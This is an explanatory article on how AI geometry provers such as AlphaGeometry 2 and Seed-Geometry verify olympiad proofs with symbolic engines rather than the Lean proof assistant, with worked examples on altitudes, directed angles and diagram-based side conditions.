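# How AI systems' olympiad geometry proofs were checked outside the Lean proof assistant

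## What does it mean to check a geometry proof without Lean?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, and AI developers use its problems to test mathematical reasoning. In *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems together scored 28 points on that year's contest. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program checks every step. The other, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry question, Problem 4, with its own geometry program instead of Lean. A year later, ByteDance Seed (2025), the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, reported 30 points. Seven of those points were for Problem 2, a geometry question that its Seed-Geometry program both proved and verified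 outside Lean. Each group's total combined its geometry points with its points for proofs written in Lean.

An IMO contestant attempts six problems, three on each of two consecutive days. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each problem earns a whole number of points up to seven, so a perfect score is 42. The leaders of the contestant's team and coordinators from the host organisation assess each solution independently, using a marking scheme that a jury of team leaders has approved, and then meet to agree on the score. A score of seven means that the human markers found the argument complete. Partial progress earns fewer points, and ByteDance's total of 30 includes two for an unfinished Problem 1.

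Human reading is the ordinary way to check an olympiad proof, and some AI results have been checked only this way. *Aristotle* (2025), a paper about a Lean-based prover, notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI entered natural-language solutions in 2025 and had human judges evaluate them. Lean and geometry engines both replace most of that reading with a program, but they do rather different jobs.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

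A proof assistant takes a theorem stated in a formal language, together with a proof, and determines whether the proof establishes the theorem. It represents the proof as a proof term, an expression in the formal logic that spells out why the statement holds. The kernel is the component that checks this term. The manual of Rocq, a proof assistant similar in design to Lean, describes its kernel as a type checker. A statement corresponds to a type, a proof of it is an expression of that type, and the kernel checks the proof by confirming that the expression has that type.

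Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Users write tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. Here is a very small proof, lightly adapted from an example by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in *Lean*:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The second line states that 3 is odd. The third line proves this by setting k to 1 and using `decide`, a tactic that settles such claims by calculation, to prove the remaining claim, 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. The kernel then receives a term containing 1 and a justification of the equation. It unfolds the definition of `odd`, substitutes 1 for k, evaluates the right-hand side and accepts the proof.

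If the 1 is changed to a 2, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Even if a bug in `decide` let the wrong number through, the kernel would evaluate the equation itself and reject the term. This is why it doesn't matter who or what wrote a Lean proof. *Trust*, by ammkrn, explains that tactics can be arbitrarily elaborate without adding to the code a user has to trust, since they can only produce a term for the kernel to check. The same is true of a language model that writes Lean.

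The idea behind this design is older than Lean. N. G. de Bruijn built Automath, the pioneering proof checker, in the late 1960s, and a standard for later systems, the de Bruijn criterion, is named after him. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, define the criterion as the possibility of independent checking by a small program. They argue that this makes it reasonable to believe software about mathematics even though most software has bugs. Finding a proof may take an enormous and unreliable program, but checking one only requires seeing whether each step obeys a short list of logical rules. The checker can therefore be small enough for a logician to read even when the proof fills megabytes, and anyone who still doubts the result can run the proof through their own checker.

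People do write such checkers for Lean. According to ammkrn in *What is the kernel?*, writing one is "not an afternoon project", but it is within reach of a determined amateur. The Lean project (2026) lists its reference kernel in C++ alongside two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and says that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Kernels do have bugs, and a program that must handle all of modern mathematics is only relatively small, but a sceptic can still inspect a specific program.

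*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes an alternative design that Robin Milner adopted in the 1970s because complete proofs filled up his machine's memory. Milner's system performed each step and then discarded it, and a protected data type ensured that only the rules of inference could create a theorem. This enforces the logic just as strictly as the de Bruijn criterion, but it leaves no certificate for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust the original kernel. A system can enforce sound rules or leave a checkable record without doing both, and geometry engines do leave a record.

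### What a symbolic engine offers instead

A symbolic engine is a program that derives geometric facts from given ones by a fixed list of rules and some algebra. Its language covers points, lines, circles, angles and lengths, and very little else. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, illustrate theirs with a theorem from school: if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, then its angles at B and C are equal. In the AlphaGeometry language the given facts take two short clauses, one naming the triangle and one equating the two sides. A question mark follows, and then the goal:

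```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

Each pair of letters names a line, and the goal is to prove that the angle from line BA to line BC equals the angle from line CB to line CA. AlphaGeometry 2's engine, DDAR (Deductive Database Arithmetic Reasoning), applies its rules to the given facts, then to the facts it derives, until nothing new follows. If the results include the goal, the engine reports success. Seed-Geometry's engine also works forward from the given facts until its rules yield nothing new (ByteDance Seed AI4Math, 2025, *Seed-Prover*).

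The rules alone are often not enough to derive the goal. A language model then proposes auxiliary points, which are points not in the problem statement. The model's role resembles that of a tactic in Lean. If the proposed point exists, a bad suggestion only wastes time, because the engine still has to derive the goal.

Having found the goal, the engine can trace backwards through the facts that led to it. The resulting list of deduction steps, which the engine offers as its proof, is the engine certificate. For the isosceles triangle, a certificate could be as short as this:

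1. AB = AC is given, so triangle ABC and triangle ACB have matching sides: AB = AC, AC = AB and BC = CB.
2. The two triangles are therefore congruent, as mirror images.
3. So the angle from BA to BC equals the angle from CB to CA.

A schoolteacher could check that in a minute. This ease of checking is a strength of the engines that Lean proofs often lack. ByteDance's Lean proof of Problem 4 in the 2025 contest, for example, is 4,000 lines long.

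But consider the move from the second step to the third. In Lean, somebody has to prove the relevant fact about congruent triangles from the axioms, once, and the kernel checks that proof too. In a symbolic engine the rule is a piece of program code, and no kernel stands behind it. The engines measure angles from one line to another, with a direction, so a rule about mirror-image triangles must reverse the direction of the angle when it passes from one triangle to the other. A programmer who forgot the reversal would have an engine that "proved" the angle from BA to BC equal to the angle from CA to CB. That would make the base angles right angles, which is impossible in any isosceles triangle. (Nobody has accused either engine of this particular slip. It only shows where an error could enter.)

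A proof checker's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its "proved" to mean that the theorem is true. This generalizes the "trusted computing base" that Appel, Michael and colleagues set out to shrink in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*. For their system, which proves programs safe, they count three things in that base: the logic, the definition of safety and the proof checker. For a Lean proof, the trusted base includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, and the computer that runs it. For a symbolic engine, it includes every deduction rule and the code that applies it, the algebra, and any facts that the program reads off a numerically drawn figure.

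The translation of the problem is part of the trusted base in both cases. *The Lean Language Reference* tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and a kernel checks only the proof. Paulson considers wrong definitions and wrong statements the most important remaining worry once a machine has fully checked a proof. He thinks they are less of a worry in mathematics, where the statements come ready-made, than in areas like computer security. Olympiad problems come ready-made in ordinary language, but somebody still has to translate them into code.

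An engine certificate could in principle satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, because a second, smaller program could check its recorded steps one by one. That program would need its own independent version of every rule, and someone would have to establish that each rule, with all its conditions, is a theorem. Rerunning the same engine on the same problem would only repeat any mistakes it contains.

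### Truth, proof and method

Arguments about machine proofs tend to confuse three questions: whether the theorem is true, whether this proof of it is correct, and whether this method of checking proofs is reliable. The answers can differ, and did long before computers. Barendregt and Wiedijk mention Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map. The theorem is true, and mathematicians later proved it with the help of a long computer calculation, but Kempe's proof was wrong. Other mathematicians had checked it by reading it, a method that usually works well but missed the mistake for years.

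The theorems in IMO geometry problems were already known to be true. The contest's regulations require countries to submit solutions with their proposed problems, so the organisers had a proof of each one before any AI system saw it. Reaching a true conclusion doesn't show that an engine is sound, because an unsound engine can reach the same conclusion through an invalid step.

Competent geometers can settle whether a particular proof is correct by reading it. If they go through an engine certificate and find that every step follows, the proof is correct, even if somebody later finds a bug in a rule that the proof never used.

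An engine's reliability matters most for the proofs that nobody reads. Chervonyi and colleagues trained their language models on around 300 million theorems that the symbolic engine had generated, and *Seed-Prover* reports a collection of 230 million geometry problems made in a similar way, far too many for people to grade. A careful reader can check the proof of a single contest problem, but a claim about a whole benchmark or training set depends almost entirely on the engine's reliability. A string of correct proofs is some evidence that an engine is reliable, but weaker evidence than it may seem, since a faulty rule that is rarely used can go undetected through many correct proofs.

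A reader can therefore doubt symbolic engines as a method and still fully accept the proof of Problem 4. Likewise, a perfect mark for that proof does not show that the engine is reliable.

### Two families of geometry provers

Geometry was an early target for automated proof. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary geometry, unlike most of mathematics, is decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine, with enough time, whether any given statement in its language is true. The general procedure is slow, so researchers developed more specialised methods, which Chervonyi and colleagues sort into two groups.

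The algebraic methods turn geometry into calculation. Wu's method places the figure in coordinates, writes the given facts as polynomial equations, and arranges these so that each introduces a new unknown coordinate. It then divides the polynomial for the conclusion by each equation in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps where certain factors equal zero. These exceptions are often degenerate figures, such as a triangle whose three corners lie on one line. The Gröbner basis method starts from the same kind of equations and tests whether the conclusion is an algebraic combination of them. The area method uses no coordinates. It rewrites the claim in terms of areas and ratios of lengths, then eliminates the constructed points one by one until only freely chosen points are left.

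These methods can be very powerful, but it is easy to lose track of the exceptions for collapsed figures. Barendregt and Wiedijk complained that computer algebra systems in general contain bugs and cannot express the side conditions on which a calculation depends. A proof assistant can express these conditions and requires a proof of each one.

Synthetic methods derive one geometric fact from another, as a school textbook does. A deductive database stores the known facts and applies rules to them until no new facts appear. The full-angle method uses angles between lines rather than rays, which removes many of the separate cases that a human proof has to consider for different arrangements of the points. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, the first AlphaGeometry used synthetic methods because they are closer to human reasoning and their lessons are more likely to carry over to other fields.

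Combining methods from different groups can solve more problems. The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of a set of 30 IMO problems, and together with Wu's method it solved 27. DDAR is partly a mixture too, because its arithmetic component solves linear equations between angles and between lengths, while the rest of the engine looks for similar triangles and sets of four points on a circle.

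## How do AlphaGeometry 2 and Seed-Geometry reach a verdict?

AlphaGeometry 2 accepts a theorem only when its symbolic engine, DDAR2, has derived the goal from the given facts. The rest of the system prepares the problem for the engine or suggests extra points for it to use.

An old theorem about altitudes is small enough to follow through the whole process. Take a triangle ABC. Drop a perpendicular from B to the line AC, meeting it at E, and another from C to the line AB, meeting it at F. The claim is that triangle AEF is similar to triangle ABC, meaning that the two have the same shape but not necessarily the same size. (The steps below follow the published descriptions of the engine. They are not the log of an actual run.)

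### Writing the problem down

The first AlphaGeometry described problems with nine predicates, which are statements about named points. `coll a b c` means that A, B and C lie on one line, `cong a b c d` that AB = CD, and `cyclic a b c d` that the four points lie on one circle. `eqangle`, as in the isosceles example, states that two angles are equal. The other five predicates cover perpendicular lines, parallel lines, equal ratios, and angles or ratios with a given value. The two altitudes need four statements:

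```
coll a e c    perp b e a c
coll a f b    perp c f a b
```

The first row puts E on line AC and makes BE perpendicular to AC. The second row does the same for F. None of the nine predicates refers to triangles, so the goal has to be broken up into equal angles or equal ratios.

Geometers call these angles from one line to another directed angles and count them modulo 180°, so a counterclockwise turn of 30° and a clockwise turn of 150° are the same angle. With directed angles, one equation covers two cases that textbooks usually treat separately for angles on a chord. Two points of the circle on the same side of the chord give equal angles, while two points on opposite sides give angles that add up to 180°.

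Chervonyi and colleagues report that the nine predicates could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and that their additions for AlphaGeometry 2 raised this to 88%. Two of the new predicates are for problems that require finding an angle or a ratio instead of proving a statement. Three others express linear equations between several angles, several lengths or several logarithms of lengths, and the 2024 contest problem needed such equations. An asterisk notation covers problems about movement, such as proving that Z stays on a fixed circle when X moves along a line. The predicates `sameclock`, `noverlap` and `lessthan` record facts that the engine reads off a drawing. The language still can't express inequalities, non-linear equations, solid geometry or problems about an unspecified number of points.

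### Making a drawing

The engine also needs a numerical diagram, which is a set of coordinates that satisfies the given facts. For the altitudes, the triangle could be A = (1, 2), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), which puts the feet at E = (16/13, 24/13) and F = (0.8, 1.6).

Diagrams were easy to draw for the first AlphaGeometry because its language allowed at most two conditions on each new point. A program could place the points in order, each where two lines or circles cross. AlphaGeometry 2 dropped that limit. Chervonyi and colleagues give the example of a triangle ABC whose incentre I, the centre of its inscribed circle, also satisfies IA = 2IB. The angle bisectors already fix the incentre, so the extra condition restricts the triangle itself, and there is no general method for constructing such a figure point by point.

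AlphaGeometry 2 searches for a drawing numerically. It starts from points placed at random, or from a partial construction, and turns each exact condition into a function that equals zero when the condition holds. Gradient descent then moves all the points at once to reduce the total error, with penalties for points that get too close together. If the error becomes small enough, a second numerical method refines the coordinates. This search found drawings for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour.

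The program includes the goal among the conditions it imposes on the drawing, so seeing the goal hold in the finished drawing is no evidence for the theorem. The engine still has to derive the goal.

### Angles and ratios as linear equations

Besides its deductive database, DDAR has a part that does algebra. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, the paper on the first AlphaGeometry, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) added this part because olympiad proofs are full of "angle chasing", in which a solver adds and subtracts angles to find the one they need. Earlier rule-based provers handled this badly because they needed a separate rule for each pattern. On a set of 30 IMO problems, the deductive database solved seven alone and 14 with the algebra.

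The algebra treats the direction of each line as an unknown. Write d(AB) for the angle from the horizontal to the line AB, modulo 180°. The angle from one line to another is then the difference of their directions, and the two perpendiculars in the altitude problem become

d(BE) = d(AC) + 90°

d(CF) = d(AB) + 90°

Parallel lines have equal directions, and an `eqangle` statement equates two differences between directions. The engine can derive that two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel by subtracting one equation from another, so Chervonyi and colleagues removed the explicit rules about perpendicular and parallel lines from DDAR2.

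Ratios need one more trick. The statement AB/CD = EF/GH isn't linear in the lengths, but its logarithm is:

log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

An equation that adds lengths can't be rewritten as a linear equation in their logarithms, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. The engine tracks linear equations between lengths as well as equations between their logarithms.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, does the rest. It picks out a set of independent unknowns and rewrites all the others in terms of them. Any expression then has a single normal form, and if two expressions have the same normal form, they are equal. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with three equations in five unknowns:

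a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

b − c = c − e

Elimination expresses a, b and c in terms of d and e. One of the results is b = d, which it finds without anyone having to guess that b and d were worth comparing.

The first two equations give 2b = 2d, which doesn't imply b = d when the unknowns are directions. Trinh and colleagues don't discuss this problem in their account of the algebra. Halving both sides is valid for lengths or their logarithms, but directions count modulo 180°, so 2b and 2d can agree when b and d differ by 90°. For example, if a = 0° and c = 90°, then b = 45° and d = 135° satisfy both equations. Geometrically, two crossing lines have two angle bisectors, at right angles to each other, and both satisfy the equation for a bisector.

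An engine that halves directions freely therefore needs another way to pick the right bisector. A check against the drawing would suffice, but the step would then depend partly on the drawing. Trinh and colleagues say that environments of this kind verify each step numerically as well as logically.

### Deriving everything that follows

The engine's two parts alternate to build the deduction closure, the set of all facts that the rules yield from the given facts. New facts from the rules go into the table of equations, and elimination then produces new equalities, which may allow more rules to apply. The engine makes no random choices. It doesn't work backwards from the goal, so it derives many facts besides the one to be proved.

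Most of the time goes into looking for similar triangles and for sets of four points that lie on the same circle. The first engine tried its rules on every combination of points. In the worst case, the work of finding similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, so doubling the points could multiply the work by 256.

DDAR2 replaces this search with hashing, a standard programming technique that files each item under a computed label, so that items with the same label are stored together. To find circles, the engine goes through every segment AB and every other point X, and files X under the label (A, B, angle AXB), with the angle in its normal form. If two points X and Y share a label, then A, B, X and Y lie on one circle, by the converse of the theorem about angles on a chord. To find similar triangles, the engine goes through all triples of points and files each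 triangle under its shape, so triangles with the same label are similar. The number of labels grows only with the cube of the number of points.

In the altitude problem there are five points, so ten segments and 30 labels for the circle search. Two of the 30 match:

1. The angle from EB to EC is d(AC) − d(BE), which is −90°, or 90° modulo 180°. The angle from FB to FC is d(CF) − d(AB), which is also 90°. Both E and F go under the label (B, C, 90°), so B, C, E and F lie on one circle.
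2. On that circle, C and F give the same angle on the chord BE. The angle from CB to CE therefore equals the angle from FB to FE, which makes d(AC) − d(BC) = d(EF) − d(AB).
3. Rearranging gives d(EF) = d(AB) + d(AC) − d(BC). The direction of EF was an independent unknown until now, and this equation ties it to the sides of the triangle.
4. The angle from EA to EF is d(EF) − d(AC), which the new equation reduces to d(AB) − d(BC). That is also the angle from BC to BA.
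5. The angle from FE to FA is d(AB) − d(EF), which reduces to d(BC) − d(AC). That is also the angle from CA to CB.
6. Two angles of AEF match two angles of ABC, so the triangles are similar.

The order of the lines in steps 4 and 5 matters. The first turn goes from EA to EF in the small triangle and from BC to BA, not BA to BC, in the large one, so AEF has the shape of ABC's mirror image.

The coordinates are consistent with all of this. The circle has its centre at (2, 0), the midpoint of BC, and radius 2. E is 10/13 to the left of the centre and 24/13 above it, so it lies on the circle because (10/13)² + (24/13)² = 676/169 = 4. F also lies on the circle because 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. The line EF has slope 4/7, so its direction is about 29.7°. The formula in step 3 gives 63.4° + 146.3° − 0° = 209.7°, which is 29.7° modulo 180°. Each side of triangle AEF is about 0.124 times the matching side of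 ABC.

A check like this shows that the theorem holds for one triangle. The numbered steps apply to other triangles as well because they don't mention coordinates. But they also rely on facts that the engine reads from the drawing: B, C, E and F are four different points, A, E and F do not lie on one line, and A, E, F run clockwise while A, B, C run counterclockwise. These opposite directions mean that the mirror-image version of the similarity rule applies. Requirements like these, which a rule needs besides its main premises, are called side conditions.

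The closure doesn't end with the similar triangles. They give AE/AB = AF/AC, which enters the table as log AE − log AB = log AF − log AC. Moving two terms across gives AE · AC = AF · AB. In school this is a separate theorem about two lines that cut a circle. DDAR2 gets it by rearranging an equation. (In the drawing, both products equal 1.)

Besides the new search, Chervonyi and colleagues rewrote the elimination in C++, which runs much faster than the original Python. They timed both engines on 25 IMO problems that neither can solve without extra points in the diagram. The old engine averaged 1,180 seconds and DDAR2 averaged 3.4. The engine has to run again after every proposed point, so a faster one allows a much wider search, though it doesn't make a proof any more reliable.

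### Adding points when the engine gets stuck

The engine fails on a slightly changed version of the altitude problem. Let H be a point with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB. The goal is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, which is the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. The problem now mentions only A, B, C and H. No two labels match, so the rules find no circle and no similar triangles, and the engine completes the closure without deriving the goal.

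Now add the feet E and F. B, C, E and F lie on a circle as before. A, E, F and H lie on another, because the angles at E and F on the segment AH are both right angles. On the second circle, the angle from AE to AH equals the angle from FE to FH, so

d(AH) − d(AC) = d(AB) + 90° − d(EF)

Substituting the earlier formula for d(EF) gives d(AH) = d(BC) + 90°, which is the goal. In the drawing, H is at (1, 1.5), directly below A.

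Trinh and colleagues use this configuration to explain how a language model can learn to suggest such points. Their program draws a random figure, runs the engine on it and picks one of the derived facts, here that HA is perpendicular to BC. It then traces which points the derivation used. These include the two feet, although H, A, B and C can be constructed without them. The program therefore moves the feet from the problem statement into the proof, and the model trains on an example in which the solver has to supply them. AlphaGeometry 2's training data comes from the same procedure, with random figures up to twice as large and proofs up to ten times as long.

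During a proof attempt, the model supplies only auxiliary points, and the engine writes every deduction. Each proposal consists of a name for a new point and the conditions that define it, such as "construct A so that AB = CD and A, E and F are collinear". The models train on complete proofs and can produce text that looks like one. When Chervonyi and colleagues had their models write whole proofs, most of the individual steps were valid, but the models could not produce a complete proof without further tuning.

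The first AlphaGeometry gave its model only the problem and the earlier constructions. AlphaGeometry 2 also gives it three lists of facts: those the engine has already derived, those it could also derive if the goal were true, and those that merely hold in the drawing. The third list may contain coincidences, which is acceptable because the lists only influence which point the model suggests.

Several beam searches then run in parallel, each keeping a fixed number of the most promising partial attempts and extending them. Some searches add one auxiliary point at a time and others several at once, and some go deep while others go wide. Each attempt ends with a run of the engine. If the run succeeds, all the searches stop. If it fails, the added points may still have led to useful facts about the original figure, so the attempt saves any new facts about the original points to a database that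 all the searches share.

Varied suggestions help the models solve many more problems. Without a search tree, the models solved two of the 26 problems that needed extra points when they made only their single most probable suggestion, and nine when they made 32 varied suggestions.

The suggested points don't have to come from a language model. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built their own DDAR-type engine and gave it randomly chosen points. It solved 25 of the 30 problems in the first AlphaGeometry's test set, matching the result reported for AlphaGeometry with its trained model. Simple heuristics, such as preferring points where three or more lines or circles meet, raised this to 28.

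### Giving one point two names

Some theorems that are awkward to prove as stated become easy when rephrased. For example, suppose the goal is to show that the intersection X of lines ℓ and m lies on a circle. The definition of X provides two lines but no angles on the circle, so the rules have little to apply to.

Chervonyi and colleagues describe a way around this:

1. Construct an auxiliary point X′ where ℓ meets the circle.
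2. Prove that X′ lies on m.
3. Both X and X′ now lie on ℓ and on m. Two different lines cross at most once, so X = X′.
4. X′ lies on the circle by construction, and therefore so does X.

The second step is the main part of the proof. It is usually easier than the original goal because X′ is on the circle by construction, so the theorems about angles on a chord apply immediately. (The paper's list of steps has X instead of X′ here, which would make the step trivial, but the figure caption is correct.) A line can meet a circle twice, so the model may propose the wrong intersection. That point doesn't lie on m, so the second step fails and the search continues.

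The first AlphaGeometry could not use this argument, because its engine did not accept two differently named points with the same coordinates. DDAR2 does, and it uses a predicate called `overlap` to record that it has proved two points equal. Any fact about one point then applies to the other. AlphaGeometry 2 relied on this for a hard problem from the 2009 IMO shortlist, the list of candidate problems for the contest. The problem starts from an equilateral triangle XYZ. AlphaGeometry 2 reflected Z across a certain line and proved that the reflection was X.

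### Tracing the proof back

Once the closure contains the goal, the engine has far more facts than a proof needs. Because it recorded how it obtained each one, it can work back from the goal to build the engine certificate.

Rule-based steps are fairly easy to trace. Algebraic steps are harder because elimination mixes the equations together, so a result may appear to depend on all of them. For each algebraic step, the engine in the first AlphaGeometry solves a separate optimization problem to find the smallest set of original equations that combine to give the result. The program also tries to discard auxiliary points by removing some of them and rerunning the engine to check whether the goal still follows.

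The program fills in some steps of the written proof after it has found the proof. The first engine stored equal segments, collinear points and points on a common circle in linked structures, which had some of the simpler rules built in. For instance, if AB = CD and CD = EF, the structure already groups all three segments, so the engine doesn't need to apply a separate rule. Trinh and colleagues explain that the program writes out such steps only when it turns the finished proof into text.

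Tracing can also reveal that a theorem holds more generally than stated. In the first AlphaGeometry's translation of Problem 1 from the 2004 IMO, a point O was the midpoint of a side, but the certificate never used this, so the conclusion holds without it.

### How Seed-Geometry differs

Seed-Geometry has the same overall structure as AlphaGeometry 2 but builds on a different system, TongGeometry. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University presented TongGeometry in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

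TongGeometry's engine uses only a deductive database, with no separate algebraic part, but it solved 18 of the same 30 problems without auxiliary points, against 14 for the first AlphaGeometry's engine. To generate problems, AlphaGeometry starts from random figures and deliberately avoids problems written by people, while TongGeometry used statistics from 196 real olympiad problems to steer its search towards similar figures. Seed-Geometry follows TongGeometry's approach, using statistics from more than 20 years of competitions.

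Zhang and colleagues print two complete proofs that TongGeometry found for the 2024 contest's geometry problem, of 33 and 46 steps. They give a good idea of what a certificate looks like in this family of systems. One line reads:

```
[25] eqcircle (None, CPY, None, PYZ) because eqangle (PCY, PZY)[21]
```

C, P, Y and Z lie on one circle because two angles on the segment PY are equal, by line 21. The same rule put B, C, E and F on a circle in the altitude problem.

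Many of the premises in these proofs are marked 0 instead of with a line number, and the proofs contain no argument for them. Some follow immediately from the construction, but others take some work to prove. For example, line 15 of the first proof relies on an equality between an angle at a point where the inscribed circle touches the triangle and an angle at C, on the circle through A, B and C. A competent geometer can prove this equality in a few lines, and a 2024 IMO gold medallist judged both proofs correct. But a program that rechecked only the numbered lines would not verify the premises marked 0.

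According to *Seed-Prover*, Seed-Geometry is a major redesign of TongGeometry. One change is to its language, which describes a figure as a sequence of ruler-and-compass constructions, whereas AlphaGeometry 2 lists conditions that the points must satisfy. These sequences can get very long, so Seed-Geometry groups common ones into composite actions. For example, one action constructs the isogonal conjugate of a point in a triangle. To find it by hand, one draws a line from each corner through the point, reflects each line in the angle bisector at that corner, and takes the point where the three reflected lines meet. Two other actions construct the centres of similitude of two circles, the points from which one circle can be enlarged or shrunk onto the other.

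The composite actions shorten the problem text for the language model and save the engine some intermediate steps. They also put more of the geometry inside the program, since each action has to construct the point that its name describes.

ByteDance also rewrote the engine in C++, which made it roughly 100 times faster than TongGeometry's Python version. In a little over seven days, the new engine generated 230 million training problems, all of which need auxiliary points. ByteDance then used them to train a policy model, which proposes the next point to construct, and a value model, which estimates how many steps remain. TongGeometry had used both kinds of model, and the value model helped with its two hardest IMO problems. In Seed-Geometry the value model hurt performance, because its estimates were often badly wrong and a wide search magnified the damage. The final system uses beam search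 with the policy model alone, and ranks partial attempts by the probability the model assigns to their constructions.

Seed-Geometry's policy model receives the figure but not the goal, which the developers found made both training and solving more manageable. AlphaGeometry 2 does nearly the opposite and even gives its models the facts that would follow if the goal were true. Seed-Geometry's model suggests points that tend to be useful in figures like the one given, and only the engine compares the results with the goal. The model proposes one point at a time because asking for the whole sequence at once gave much worse results.

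*Seed-Prover* describes the search in far more detail than the deductions. It says that Seed-Geometry's engine checks "applicable rules until closure is reached", but it does not list the rules or their side conditions, or say whether the engine proves those conditions, reads them off a drawing or assumes them. For example, a rule that puts four points on a circle needs the points to be distinct, and a rule about similar triangles needs to distinguish a triangle from its mirror image. The paper doesn't explain how Seed-Geometry handles either requirement. It also doesn't mention double points or say whether the redesign added an algebraic part like AlphaGeometry 2's. Seed-Geometry's developers remark that the IMO problems that AlphaGeometry 2 solves and their system doesn't are computation problems, which they think AlphaGeometry 2 may handle with its algebraic engine. This suggests that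 Seed-Geometry has no comparable part.

TongGeometry's technical details were still unreported as of December 2025, according to Duan and colleagues, who work on the same kind of engine.

AlphaGeometry 2's paper also does not list the rules that the system uses, though it has an appendix of inequality rules that the system does not use. For the first AlphaGeometry, Trinh and colleagues refer readers to a published list from an earlier prover. Chervonyi and colleagues promised a public Python version of the DDAR2 engine, along with 27 translated IMO problems and their drawings and solutions, so the rules can at least be read in the code.

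## What does a proof show when some of its facts are read off a diagram?

The proof about the altitudes relied on side conditions that the engine settled by a diagram check, which means it read them off a single drawing instead of deriving them. An accurate drawing shows whether a condition holds in that figure, but the problem usually allows many other figures, and the condition might fail in some of them.

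People have long read facts off diagrams too. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) notes that when Euclid applies an earlier theorem in a later proof, he doesn't check that the figure meets the theorem's non-degeneracy conditions, which exclude collapsed figures. The paper also quotes Wu, the inventor of Wu's method, who thought traditional geometry proofs could never be fully rigorous because nobody can guarantee that a collapsed case won't turn up partway through.

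### The conditions that AlphaGeometry 2 records

Chervonyi and colleagues write their diagram checks into the proof as explicit statements, using the predicates `noverlap`, `sameclock` and `lessthan`.

`noverlap a b` means that A and B are different points. A single point doesn't determine a line, so if A = B, the direction d(AB) has no value, and neither does log AB. Points can coincide like this in the altitude problem. If the triangle has a right angle at C, the perpendicular from B meets AC at C, so E = C and the step that used the direction of the line CE is invalid. The theorem is still true in this case, but it needs another proof. If the right angle is at A, then E and F both coincide with A, and there is no triangle AEF.

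`sameclock a b c d e f` means that the turn from A to B to C has the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, as the turn from D to E to F. A side-angle-side rule that uses directed angles is only correct if it also compares the directions of the triangles, because directed angles are counted modulo 180°. Suppose one triangle has sides of 5 and 8 with a counterclockwise angle of 60° between them, and another has the same two sides with a clockwise angle of 120°. The two sides and the directed angle match, but the third side is 7 in the first triangle and about 11.4 in the second.

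*Euclid-Omni* (2026), which presents a rival geometry system, criticises AlphaGeometry because its way of representing angles often does not distinguish an angle from its supplement. This is true, but the orientation check restores the distinction where congruence and similarity rules need it. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), who rewrote the first AlphaGeometry's engine as *Newclid*, found that the original program already made this check, but inside the code that matched rules to points, so the check never appeared in the proofs.

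`lessthan a b c d` means that AB is shorter than CD. AlphaGeometry 2 needs it for congruence by two sides and an angle that is not between them. Take an angle of 60° at A, an adjacent side AB = 8 and an opposite side BC = 7. The law of cosines gives an equation for the third side c:

49 = 64 + c² − 8c

This simplifies to (c − 3)(c − 5) = 0, so the third side can be 3 or 5. Two triangles fit the data, and a rule that treated them as congruent would be wrong. If the opposite side is 9 instead of 7, the equation has one positive solution, about 9.7, and the triangle is unique. The triangle is always unique when the opposite side is longer than the adjacent one, and comparing the two lengths in the drawing shows whether it is.

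### What an accurate figure prevents

A well-known false proof "shows" that every triangle ABC is isosceles:

1. Let P be the point where the bisector of the angle at A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC.
2. Drop perpendiculars from P to the lines AB and AC, meeting them at F and E.
3. P is on the bisector of the angle at A, so PF = PE and AF = AE.
4. P is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so PB = PC.
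5. The right-angled triangles PFB and PEC now have two pairs of equal sides, so FB = EC.
6. Therefore AB = AF + FB = AE + EC = AC.

The first five steps are correct. The sixth assumes that F lies between A and B and that E lies between A and C, which looks obvious in a rough sketch with P inside the triangle. But unless AB = AC, P lies outside the triangle, and one of the two feet falls beyond the end of its side. For example, if AB = 8, AC = 5 and the angle at A is 60°, then AF and AE are both 6.5 and FB and EC are both 1.5, so AB = AF + FB but AC = AE − EC.

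An engine that took the order of the points from an accurate drawing would subtract in the second case and so would not reach the false conclusion. Many engines also check each new statement against the drawing. Sicca and colleagues check every statement numerically before trying to derive it, and AB = AC would fail that check in a triangle with sides of 8 and 5.

The same figure shows why `lessthan` is needed. The triangles ABP and ACP share the side AP, have PB = PC, and have equal angles of 30° at A. Without the `lessthan` check, a side-side-angle rule would make them congruent and imply that 8 = 5. In the drawing, AP is about 7.5 and PB is about 4.0, so the side opposite the angle is the shorter one and the check blocks the rule.

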